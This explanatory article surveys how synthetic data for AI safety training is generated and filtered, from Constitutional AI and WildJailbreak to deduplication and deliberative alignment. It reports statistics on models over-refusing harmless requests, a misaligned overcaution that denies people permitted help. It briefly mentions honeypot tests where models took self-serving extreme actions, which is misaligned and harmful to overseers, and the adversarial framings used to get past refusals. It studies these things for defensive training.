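# Synthetic Training Data for AI Safety: How It Is Generated and Mixed

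## What is synthetic safety data, and where does it enter training?

Synthetic safety data consists of training examples that a language model has written, wholly or in part, and that developers use to make that model or another one behave safely. An example can be an article, a conversation, a pair of rival answers to one question, or a question alone. The data usually serves two competing aims, teaching a model to decline requests that could cause serious harm and to keep answering harmless requests that merely sound alarming.

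### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of training for a family of models whose data and code are all public. Those models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Developers use "midtraining" loosely, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition of it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, on specialised data that still includes some general text.

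Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces in part, post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2.1 million examples, continues with training on about 150,000 preference pairs, and ends with reinforcement learning (RL).

In pretraining and midtraining, safety data takes the form of documents. Safety work at this stage includes both filtering the corpus and adding synthetic documents to it. Reflection, for example, filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of the corpus for its open-weight model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and short stories about AI systems that act in line with its constitution,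 a written account of how Claude should behave and why. A model trains on these texts as it does on web pages, by predicting the next token, and in Anthropic's tests it misbehaved less afterwards.

SFT trains a model to produce a finished answer to a given prompt. The training loss commonly counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write like the assistant and not like the user. For Beam, a model wrote the answers with Reflection's safety policy in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Reflection deleted the policy before training, so the trained model has to supply the principles itself.

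A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Some developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which then scores new answers. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the assistant to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The pairs don't have to come from a stronger model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) sampled them from the model they had just fine-tuned. Developers also reuse prompts across training stages. In the Olmo 3 recipe, the same three safety collections supply about 110,000 SFT examples, or about 5% of the SFT data, and about 27,000 preference pairs, or nearly 18% of the preference data.

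In RL, the dataset holds prompts and a scoring rule, and the model under training writes the answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the small model Qwen3-4B generated eight answers to each harmful prompt in a public collection. The team kept its own moderation model, Qwen3Guard, out of the final safety evaluation to avoid rewarding a model that had only learned to satisfy one scorer. Under Reflection's rule for Beam, the model passes on a harmless prompt only if it answers, and on a harmful prompt if it refuses or steers the conversation to something safe. The model judge that applies the rule also receives context, such as the plain request behind a disguised one, because a disguise can mislead the judge too.

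### Constitutional AI and the reasons for generating data

Training on a model's corrections to its own answers goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic. Training an assistant by human feedback had typically taken tens of thousands of human judgements. The Anthropic team kept human judgements of helpfulness but replaced those of harmfulness with 16 short written principles.

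The first of the method's two phases starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which complies with harmful requests. In a mild example from the paper, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model provides it. The researchers then prompt the model to criticise its reply against a principle, and the critique identifies the invasion of privacy. When prompted to rewrite the reply, the model declines the request and explains why. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them model-written, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

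In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. A preference model is trained on a mix of these AI-labelled pairs and pairs that humans labelled for helpfulness, and it then supplies the reward for RL.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to assistants trained on human harmlessness labels, partly because the rating instructions had changed. The team now told raters to favour answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the subject, whereas the older labels had rewarded dodging. The automatic critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions that followed them were generally less harmful than the first drafts. With too much RL, the model became harsh or added the same soothing phrases to most of its replies.

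One of the team's motives was speed. When the aim of training changes, a developer can edit the principles and regenerate the data without another round of human labelling. Cost matters too. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, which presents a content classifier rather than an assistant, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) note that safety labelling often needs trained reviewers and therefore costs substantially more per example than ordinary language annotation. That cost grows with each language a developer wants to cover. Neuwinger and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers for such work as slow and costly. Their automated pipeline turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million validated prompts in 44 languages.

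Another reason to use synthetic data is that reading and writing harmful material for a living is unpleasant, and employers have to look after the annotators who do it. Singh and colleagues generate data mainly for harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for people to write out, but human-labelled examples are still the largest source in their training set. Generation can also be difficult because a well-trained model may refuse to write or even translate a harmful prompt, whatever the purpose.

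### Four kinds of prompt

Safety training data needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that a model learns when to answer and when to refuse. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, the first open training set to combine four kinds of prompt. Its requests are either harmful or harmless, and each type is worded either plainly or adversarially, meaning with role-play or another framing typical of attempts to get round a model's refusals.

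| Kind of prompt | What it contains | Wanted response | Examples in WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | A direct request for something dangerous, illegal or abusive | Refusal with an explanation | 50,050 |
| Plain, harmless | An ordinary question that shares words or a topic with a harmful one | Full answer | 50,050 |
| Adversarial, harmful | A harmful request inside a disguise | Refusal with an explanation | 82,728 |
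| Adversarial, harmless | A similar disguise around an innocent request | Full answer | 78,706 |

Models wrote nearly all of the dataset. GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. GPT-4 and Mixtral then rewrote the harmful prompts in adversarial form, and each rewritten prompt kept the refusal written for its plain original.

To find out whether all four kinds matter, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions plus different parts of the set. With all four kinds, the model gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the adversarial harmful test prompts and refused 1.6% of the adversarial harmless ones. Training on only the harmful half reduced harmful answers to 0.2% but raised refusals of adversarial harmless prompts to 54.4%, because the model had learned to refuse the adversarial wording itself. With only plain prompts, the model still gave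 harmful answers to 57.5% of the adversarial harmful prompts, not far below the 71.0% for a model trained with no safety data. Training on only adversarial prompts led to harmful answers to 20.8% of plainly worded requests, compared with 3.1% for the full set.

The adversarial test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts, so these figures probably overstate how well the full set works. The benefit of harmless examples was also uneven. On plainly worded harmless questions from an independent test, the model trained only on harmful prompts refused 10.0%, only slightly more than the 8.8% refused by the model trained on the full set.

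Later developers have kept this scheme. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) starts with WildJailbreak and sorts the data it adds into the same four groups. Reflection's RL data for Beam also includes "gray-area" prompts, where the line between harmful and harmless is not sharp.

### From a generated prompt to a training example

Borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, take some care to write. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a programmer's question about stopping a program but contains a violent verb and the name of an animal. A question about how lock picks work is closer to being harmful, because burglars have reason to ask it as well as hobbyists, novelists and people locked out of their homes.

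*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a pipeline that could draft such a question and develop it into a finished example. A model first reads existing harmful prompts and extracts the people, places, objects and ideas in them, along with the links between them. In this case, it might extract a lock, a door and a set of tools. Starting from many such extracts keeps the later prompts from all sounding alike.

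A second model, the generator, uses the extract to write a question that looks suspicious but is harmless. First drafts tend to be stilted, with the user citing a thesis or research project to justify the question. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for building safety tests, instructs a generator to avoid this by writing short, conversational questions, mostly eight to fifteen words long, that don't over-explain a legitimate purpose, since real users tend to assume good faith. A better draft would be "How does a lock pick actually open a normal door lock?"

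The draft then has to survive three checks:

1. A discriminator model judges whether the question is truly unsafe or only looks it. If the draft had drifted towards entering somebody else's house, this feedback would send the generator back to rewrite it.
2. Several other models receive the question, and the pipeline keeps it only if at least one of them refuses. A question that every model already answers would teach little about over-refusal.
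3. A final model confirms that the question is both harmless and likely to provoke refusals.

After removing near-duplicates and balancing the set across 44 topics, the team has another model write each answer to a fixed outline. For the lock question, the answer would distinguish curiosity about locks or opening one's own front door from opening locks on other people's property. It would explain in general terms how a lock's pins hold it shut, suggest a locksmith for anyone locked out, and end with a brief caution. The finished example contains only the question and this answer.

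*OR-Bench* (2024) uses an older, simpler recipe. It starts with generated harmful prompts, has a model rewrite them as harmless ones, and filters out any that remain harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that the same models refused an average of 6% of OR-Bench prompts and 40% of FalseReject prompts. Much of that difference is by design, because FalseReject includes only questions that at least one model has refused.

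Developers can reuse the same question in later training stages with little change. Adding a curt refusal, marked as the worse reply, turns the example into a preference pair. For RL, developers can remove the answer and label the prompt harmless.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal rate

Two figures describe how well such training has worked:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** = harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer ÷ all harmful test prompts
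- **Over-refusal rate** = harmless test prompts that the model refuses ÷ all harmless test prompts

Lower is better for both ASR and over-refusal rate, but either one alone is easy to drive to zero. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Bai and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which would be harmless but completely useless. A model that never refuses has an over-refusal rate of 0% but may help with any request, however harmful.

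Pooling harmful and harmless prompts into one score can hide a model's tendency to refuse harmless ones. The WildJailbreak test that the Qwen3Guard team used has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so a model that refused them all would be right about 90% of the time. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives the two groups equal weight, so the same model would score 50%.

Current models show the same problem in milder form. Neuwinger and colleagues tested several open models on harmful prompts in up to 60 languages and on harmless counterparts built from the same sentences. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of the harmful prompts, but it also refused 32% of the harmless counterparts in one test and 45% in the other. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers equally rarely and refused only 3.5% and 17% of the harmless counterparts, so a model can avoid harmful answers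 without heavy over-refusal.

Both rates depend on the test prompts and their labels. In one test, Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to the original English prompts, but its ASR averaged 13.7% after the prompts were translated. Safety experts who reviewed a sample from the study agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals counted as errors may have been reasonable.

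Both rates are also needed to judge what each training stage does. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) evaluates the released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. For the version without written-out reasoning, the share of unsafe answers on one benchmark fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after SFT, rose during preference training and ended at 3.9% after RL. By this measure the model was safest after SFT, but the measure does not count how many harmless requests the model refused.

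Neuwinger and colleagues further trained the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B on their own data and measured its attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal. Supervised fine-tuning cut ASR from 21.5% to 4.3% but raised over-refusal from 2.7% to 28.4%. Preference training then lowered ASR to 2.9% and over-refusal to 19.8%. Preference training can evidently help or hurt, depending on the preference pairs and the starting model.

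RL shifted Beam towards refusal. Compared with the SFT model, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The RL data contained five harmful prompts for every harmless one, which may have contributed. Reflection then merged this safety-trained model with one trained for capability, which restored most of the lost helpfulness but somewhat reduced refusals of harmful requests. In Reflection's conversational tests, the released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

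## How are varied prompts generated at scale?

The WildJailbreak dataset contains more than 260,000 prompts. Developers can't produce that many useful prompts by sending a model the same request repeatedly, because the results soon begin to repeat, so they vary the request. Some have a model split the task into narrower and narrower subtasks, and others choose topics, personas and lengths at random before the model writes anything. They then remove duplicates and check which kinds of harm the remaining prompts cover.

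### Why repeated requests give near-duplicates

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one. If the prompt is always the same, the probabilities for the first words of the answer are too. Most answers therefore begin with the same few openings and topics, each of which makes a familiar continuation more likely. Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that increases the chance of sampling unlikely tokens, but at high settings the text becomes garbled.

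A model would sometimes repeat itself even if all its ideas for prompts were equally likely. With N such ideas, n requests would yield about N × (1 − e^(−n/N)) different ones on average. If N is 1,000, the first 1,000 requests would yield about 632 different ideas, and another 2,000 requests would add only about 318. Real models produce some ideas much more often than others, so they repeat themselves sooner.

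NVIDIA generated a first batch of 50,000 financial news headlines across 13 categories, using a fairly high temperature. Removing near-duplicates left 17,348, a loss of 65%. The loss might be smaller for safety prompts, because headlines are short and formulaic, but repeating the same request to get a larger batch would still produce near-duplicates.

### Branching generation

In an appendix, Kutasov and colleagues describe how Anthropic generates the documents that teach Claude its constitution. Claude lists broad categories, divides them into narrower ones, and then writes the documents. Every request includes the same preamble explaining the dataset's purpose. For the constitution documents, the preamble specifies realistic texts in a range of tones, some of them critical, with no invented facts about the outside world.

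The process has five layers:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Claude splits each type into subtypes, which gives several thousand in total. One example is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
3. Claude writes several drafts for a subtype within one context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. The earlier drafts remain visible, which makes it easier to write something different.
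4. A new instance of Claude reviews each draft against the constitution and rewrites it, or copies it unchanged if it needs no improvement.
5. The team scores the documents for consistency with the constitution and keeps only those that score well.

A calculation with round numbers shows how quickly the number of branches grows. The figure of 100 types comes from Anthropic's description, while the 30 subtypes per type, ten drafts per subtype and 80% pass rate are assumptions.

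| Layer | Calculation | Items | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | One list | 100 | 1 |
| Subtypes | 100 × 30 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Drafts | 3,000 × 10 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Rewrites | One per draft | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Scores | 80% of 30,000 pass | 24,000 | 30,000 |

In this example, planning the variety takes 101 of the roughly 63,000 requests, and rewriting and scoring take nearly all the rest. At 2,000 tokens each, the 24,000 documents would total 48 million tokens. Anthropic's full collection, which combined several kinds of document, exceeded 300 million. A developer could reach that size by writing about six times as many drafts per subtype, but adding subtypes instead should produce less repetition.

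Anthropic also uses branching to write prompts for conversations. In one dataset, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. The researchers gave Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour they wanted to prevent, which was taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude listed relevant principles, proposed types of prompt for each principle, and invented a scenario for each type. It then turned each scenario into a system prompt and a user message. In one example, a security specialist at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval.

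Claude then revised these prompts according to written guidance, because too many system prompts began with "You are" and too many users introduced themselves by name or gave more background than a real person would. Without this revision, the trained model misbehaved in 2% of honeypot tests, which offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave, compared with about 1% for the full process. The difference was within the margin of error. Rewriting the answers had a far larger effect. Both versions started from the same branching structure, so the experiment tested the polish of the prompts rather than their variety.

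In branching, the model chooses the branches. If Claude never lists a certain type of document or situation, no later layer will add it. Developers who already know which differences matter can specify them in advance.

### Topics, intents, personas and lengths

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues at the company Multiverse Computing, 2026) applies this more controlled approach to political persuasion. The researchers wanted a model to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. Their generator expands politics into subtopics, lists several user goals, or intents, for each one, and then writes each request from the point of view of a persona.

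The team used a fixed pool of 38 personas, 10 of them moderates and 28 with various radical views. Any persona can be combined with any intent, so 50 subtopics with ten intents each, for example, would allow 19,000 combinations. The team stored the subtopic, intent, persona and target length with every prompt so it could later count the prompts in each category. The finished set contained 40,293 harmful prompts.

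Length needed its own control because the generator, left alone, favoured short prompts. For each prompt, the team drew a target from four ranges:

| Target length | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|
| 2–4 words | 1 in 6 |
| 4–8 words | 1 in 6 |
| 8–15 words | 1 in 3 |
| More than 15 words | 1 in 3 |

A model trained on the resulting prompts refused harmful political requests more often, at every length, than one trained on prompts of uncontrolled length. The gap was widest for requests of two to eight words. This is only suggestive evidence that controlling length helped, because the team produced the comparison prompts by a different method, and those prompts covered long requests better than short ones.

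### Written lists of permitted and forbidden content

Developers also generate prompts to train filters, which are separate models that screen what users send and what an assistant writes. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025 and a second version in January 2026. The method starts with lists of permitted and forbidden content. A model generates examples from both lists, and the examples are then rewritten to vary their language and style so that the filter doesn't depend on one way of phrasing a request.

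The permitted list is meant to stop the filter from blocking an entire subject. If the forbidden list covers instructions for making a poison, the permitted list might cover how hospitals treat poisoning. López-Ávila and colleagues class the method as an external defence because the data trains the filter and leaves the assistant unchanged.

An assistant learns to imitate its fine-tuning examples, so developers keep harmful answers out of them. A filter's training data has to include both harmful and harmless answers because the filter learns to tell them apart.

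### NVIDIA's content-safety pipeline

Singh and colleagues' Nemotron 3.5 moderator is also a filter, one that classifies text and images together. Part of its training data comes from an eight-stage pipeline that begins by collecting seeds, the starting material for generation, and ends with labelling. NVIDIA uses the pipeline mainly to produce refusals and adversarial prompts.

Generation also supplies rare combinations of labels. A request and its answer can each be safe or unsafe, but people who write and label examples rarely come across a safe request that receives an unsafe answer. NVIDIA therefore generated examples of this combination, according to its model card, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026). Four models supplied answers for the training set, including an internal one that NVIDIA had trained to give unsafe responses.

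Three models then acted as judges and labelled some of the synthetic data. Two of them, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 27B, were also among the four that wrote answers. Some labels may come from a model judging its own work, which could make shared blind spots harder to notice.

Models can also reword prompts written by people. In a post about *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B*, the previous version of the moderator, NVIDIA describes using models to restate such prompts in a different English dialect or tone. Synthetic examples made up only about 10% of that version's training data.

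Generated prompts don't always save human effort. In one arrangement that Singh and colleagues tried, a model wrote a prompt and a description of an accompanying image, and annotators searched an approved collection for a matching picture. In another, annotators wrote their own prompts for real images they were given. The team had expected the first to be quicker, but it was 25–30% slower because suitable pictures were hard to find.

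### What NeMo Data Designer automates

Developers have usually built such pipelines from one-off scripts, which are hard to inspect or reuse. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source NVIDIA tool that replaces the scripts with a description of the finished dataset. The developer defines a table one column at a time. Some columns hold values drawn at random from a chosen distribution, some hold text a model writes from earlier columns, and others hold the results of checks.

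A table for safety prompts might start with randomly drawn values for the category of harm, language, persona and length, each in its own column. In the next column, a model would write a prompt to fit those values, and in the last, a model judge would record whether the prompt fits. The draws can depend on one another, so a developer could use different personas for different languages. Random draws are cheaper and more predictable than requests to a model. Greco and colleagues recommend giving the model concrete conditions like these rather than just telling it to "be diverse".

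Once the developer has described the columns, the software takes over much of the routine work:

- It works out which columns depend on which, and starts each piece of writing as soon as its inputs are ready.
- It adjusts the number of simultaneous requests to what the model's server can handle, and retries those that fail.
- It saves completed groups of rows, so an interrupted run can resume.
- It keeps rejected examples together with the checks they failed.

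Developers can preview a small sample before paying for a full run. They still have to choose the categories, their proportions and the standard for acceptance.

Filtering can upset those proportions. In one application, the tool generated database queries, and the checks rejected about 68% of 300,000 candidates. If a safety dataset started with equal numbers of prompts about fraud and weapons, and 90% of the fraud prompts passed the checks but only 45% of the weapons prompts did, fraud would make up two thirds of the accepted set. Greco and colleagues advise comparing the filtered mix with the original plan, then adjusting the seeds or the random draws to correct it.

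### Seeding from real prompts

Models have difficulty imitating how people write to them. According to Anthropic's guidance for revising prompts, users tend to give information in no particular order, whereas generated messages are long and well organised. Real prompts can supply this roughness. WildJailbreak, for instance, took its adversarial framings from conversations between real users and chatbots and used models to apply them to new requests.

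Generating many examples from each seed also multiplies whatever the seed contains, including private information. Greco and colleagues report that before the security company CrowdStrike used NeMo Data Designer to write descriptions of its analysts' database queries, it removed duplicate queries and deleted sensitive values while preserving each query's structure. The same precaution makes sense for users' prompts, since a name or address left in one seed could end up in dozens of generated examples.

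Real data is also lopsided. In NVIDIA's example, financial news is full of earnings reports and share prices but has little about credit ratings or product approvals. Requests for dangerous help are likely to be just as uneven, with some serious kinds hardly appearing. Developers can take the wording from real prompts but set the proportion of each kind themselves.

### Removing near-duplicates

The simplest way to find duplicates is to compare strings of characters. López-Ávila and colleagues compared each new prompt with earlier ones on the same subtopic and intent, and regenerated it if the similarity reached 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. After three failed attempts, the generator moved on. This method takes little compute, but it misses prompts that express the same idea in different words, such as "How does a lock pick work?" and "What lets burglars' tools open a door?"

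Embeddings can catch such cases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the lists' overall size. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in exactly the same direction. NVIDIA treated headlines that scored above 0.90 as duplicates.

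The number of comparisons needed to check every text against every other grows with the square of the number of texts, so NVIDIA sorted the headlines into groups with similar embeddings and compared headlines only within each group. With n texts in k equal groups, this takes roughly n² ÷ k comparisons. For 500,000 headlines, 500 groups required about 500 million comparisons, whereas 13 groups would have required about 19 billion. This method can miss near-duplicates that fall into different groups.

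NVIDIA compared each new batch of headlines with everything it had already kept, then used the results to change the next request. It looked for headlines that were unusual within their group and inserted three per category as examples for the model to follow. An example qualified only if its similarity to every earlier example was below 0.80. After 82 rounds, the company had generated about 2.87 million headlines and kept 502,536. The share of new headlines per batch fell from 35% at the start to about 15% at the end.

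The search for novelty pushed the headlines towards more obscure subjects. Early ones reported the profits of well-known companies, while later ones included a record order for a specialised car adhesive. A safety dataset built this way could drift towards elaborate requests that few people would make, so a developer would also need to keep enough ordinary ones.

The threshold for duplicates also needs care in safety work because a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart may differ by only a word or two, and their embeddings may be very close. Removing one would discard the contrast that the pair was meant to teach. Developers can avoid this by deduplicating harmful and harmless prompts separately.

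### Measuring coverage of a harm taxonomy

A dataset without duplicates can still leave out whole areas of harm. To find such gaps, developers use a harm taxonomy, a list of categories such as violence, fraud and malware. Singh and colleagues adapted one with 13 core categories and several finer ones, and added economic harm, which covers predatory lending and market manipulation. Their moderator's standard instructions list 24 categories, including one called "Other". Developers don't all use the same taxonomy, so coverage figures are hard to compare between datasets.

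The most direct way to measure variety is to count the accepted prompts in each category and compare the counts with a target. Developers can also count combinations, such as category and language or category and length. *CultureGuard* (2025) introduces a dataset suited to such counts, with 386,661 examples in nine languages, all labelled under one taxonomy. A jury of models labelled the synthetic examples, so any systematic labelling errors would distort the counts.

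NVIDIA used such counts to correct the mix of its headlines as it generated them. After each round, it divided each category's target share by its actual share, limited this ratio to between 0.2 and 5, and multiplied the target by the ratio to get the category's weight for the next round. It then rescaled the weights to add up to 100%. For example, a category with a target of 1% and an actual share of 0.5% would get a weight of 2% before rescaling. Rare categories ended up close to their targets, but "Other" remained too large.

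Counting the categories that contain at least one prompt doesn't show how evenly the prompts are distributed. López-Ávila and colleagues generated 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, divided into 18 types. Every type has some examples, but seven account for 92% of the total. The imbalance probably comes from the method, which generated five prompts for each entry in a grid. Those seven types combined a list of alarming terms with a list of safe contexts, which produced more entries than the single lists used for the other eleven.

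Prompts can also drop out late in the process because they lack an acceptable answer. When the same team gave its model one attempt to refuse each of its harmful political prompts, the model produced no usable refusal for 8,009 of them (nearly 20%). These may well be the prompts a model can learn most from, though many developers would simply discard them. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a refusal. Counting prompts before generating the refusals would have overstated the coverage of the training data.

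Similarity scores can show repetition within a category that simple counts do not. After each round, NVIDIA plotted how similar its headlines were to one another. In the early rounds, many pairs scored close to 1, a sign that the model was reusing a few patterns. In later rounds, the scores fell and then levelled off. A developer could make the same plot for each category of harm to find categories whose many prompts repeat a few ideas.

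None of these measures can detect a harm that the taxonomy leaves out. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter from Meta, has a category for elections, but it covers only false information about how elections work. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that this definition excludes political manipulation, which they wanted their model to refuse. A dataset could cover the category completely and still contain no requests for targeted propaganda.

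## How are the answers written, revised and filtered?

Developers have four main ways to get an answer for each training prompt. They can attach a fixed refusal, ask a stronger model to write one, sample answers from the model they are about to train and keep the acceptable ones, or give a model extra guidance while it writes and delete the guidance before training.

### Four sources of answers

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, compared these sources on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They paired the fixed refusals with a fixed piece of reasoning. To represent stronger models, they used SafeChain and STAR-1, two public datasets of answers from larger models. The model being trained wrote the guided answers itself. For harmful prompts, it received a temporary instruction saying that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. It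 received no instruction for harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 then removed unsafe answers.

These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first column of figures averages three tests, and the last averages four math and science tests.

| Source of the training answers | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
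| Fixed refusal | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| Larger model (SafeChain) | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| Larger model (STAR-1) | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| The model itself, with temporary guidance | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

Fixed refusals take the least work to produce, but they train a model to refuse regardless of the request's content. After this training, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave fewer harmful answers than the version trained on guided answers (30.7% against 37.4%), but it also refused 83.6% of harmless test prompts.

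SafeChain made the 8-billion-parameter model less safe, raising harmful answers from 4.5% to 39.0% on one of the three tests. Imitating a larger model can therefore reduce the safety that a smaller model already had. However, the methods differed in their prompts and training settings as well as in the source of the answers. In one case, a stronger model's data gave the safer result: on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, STAR-1 improved safety more than guided self-generation did, although it also harmed reasoning more.

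Lee and colleagues explain the advantage of a model's own answers with a formula. Suppose that a filter accepts a share α of the answers a model would give to some prompt. Let p be the model's distribution of answers, p⁺ the same distribution restricted to accepted answers, and r any other distribution of accepted answers that a developer might train on. Then:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right does not depend on the source of the answers. The second is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the model's own accepted answers require the smallest change. To fit answers from another model, the model must also adopt that model's habits of writing and reasoning.

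Two measurements fit this account. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's own guided answers were much more predictable to it than STAR-1's, with a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step) of 1.55 against 7.35. Training the same model on guided answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered its reasoning score by 22.6 percentage points, so a mismatch can hurt reasoning even when the other model is no larger.

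### What a filter cannot add

The simplest approach is to sample the model's own answers without guidance and keep the safe ones. The formula alone favours this approach, but it made Qwen3-8B slightly worse when Lee and colleagues tried it. They sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the classifier accepted all five. The average of the three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after. Training on answers sampled with guidance lowered it to 4.5%.

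The filter kept a prompt only if all five answers were safe, so it removed the prompts the model could have learned the most from and left examples that mostly show what the model already does. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability α, all five answers are safe with probability α⁵. A prompt that the model answers safely 95% of the time therefore has a 77% chance of being kept, while one that it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance.

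A looser rule would keep a prompt if at least one of n answers is safe, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the chance that a single answer is safe. If the model answers a prompt safely 1% of the time, five attempts would produce a safe answer in about 5% of cases and a hundred attempts in about 63%. Extra sampling can recover difficult prompts, but it takes considerable compute, and a rare safe answer may be safe by luck, without sound reasoning.

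A filter that relies on a single judge lets that judge's systematic mistakes into the data, so some developers use the majority vote of several judges. If three judges each mislabelled 10% of answers and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Judges built from similar models tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

In *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for models that process images as well as text, several models vote on whether each of 53,101 queries is safe. Nine models then answer every query, and two reward models score the answers, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. A combined score determines the preference pair. Scoring helpfulness separately should stop a curt refusal from being preferred merely because it is harmless.

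Unlike the Qwen3Guard team, Lee and colleagues used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter training answers and to count harmful answers after training. This may make any method that trains on answers the classifier accepts look safer than it is. The problem affects the comparison between guided and unguided answers less, because both sets passed through the same filter.

### Guidance that developers remove before training

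A filter can only choose among the answers a model writes, so developers often change what the model writes. In one method, system-prompt injection, they put temporary guidance in the system prompt, as Reflection did with its safety policy for Beam.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an influential form of the method, which the company used for its o-series, its first reasoning models. OpenAI started with a model trained to be helpful but not trained on safety data. For each safety prompt, it put the relevant part of its written policy in the system prompt, and the model wrote a chain of thought that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the policy scored the results. OpenAI kept the high-scoring ones, removed the policy from the system prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples. It then used the same reward model for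 reinforcement learning.

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the revised answers and the preference labels, but the model being trained never learns their text. In deliberative alignment, the chain of thought discusses the policy, so the model learns both what the policy says and how to apply it. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted adversarial prompts better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the data contributed.

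In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more cleanly how much of the benefit remains when the guidance is removed. They gave two 14-billion-parameter models a set of written rules in the prompt, then removed the rules and trained the models on answers they had written under them. On six collections of adversarial harmful prompts, Qwen3-14B answered safely 20.8% of the time with no rules, 83.8% with the rules in its prompt, and 87.4% after training, with no rules in the prompt. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 21.9%, 84.4% and 81.1%, so training preserved nearly all of the benefit.

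Wu and colleagues improved on this by making the task harder. They started some of the model's reasoning with a flawed passage that it had to notice and correct, and gave it a hint if it failed. They excluded the flawed passage from the training loss so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. After a second round, in which the improved model wrote new data, both models answered safely about 94% of the time.

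The content of the guidance also matters. Wu and colleagues found that safety rules alone made the model overcautious, so they added general rules about helpfulness. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing candidate instructions before training by their "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful prompts for which an instruction turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and an instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the rate is 45%.

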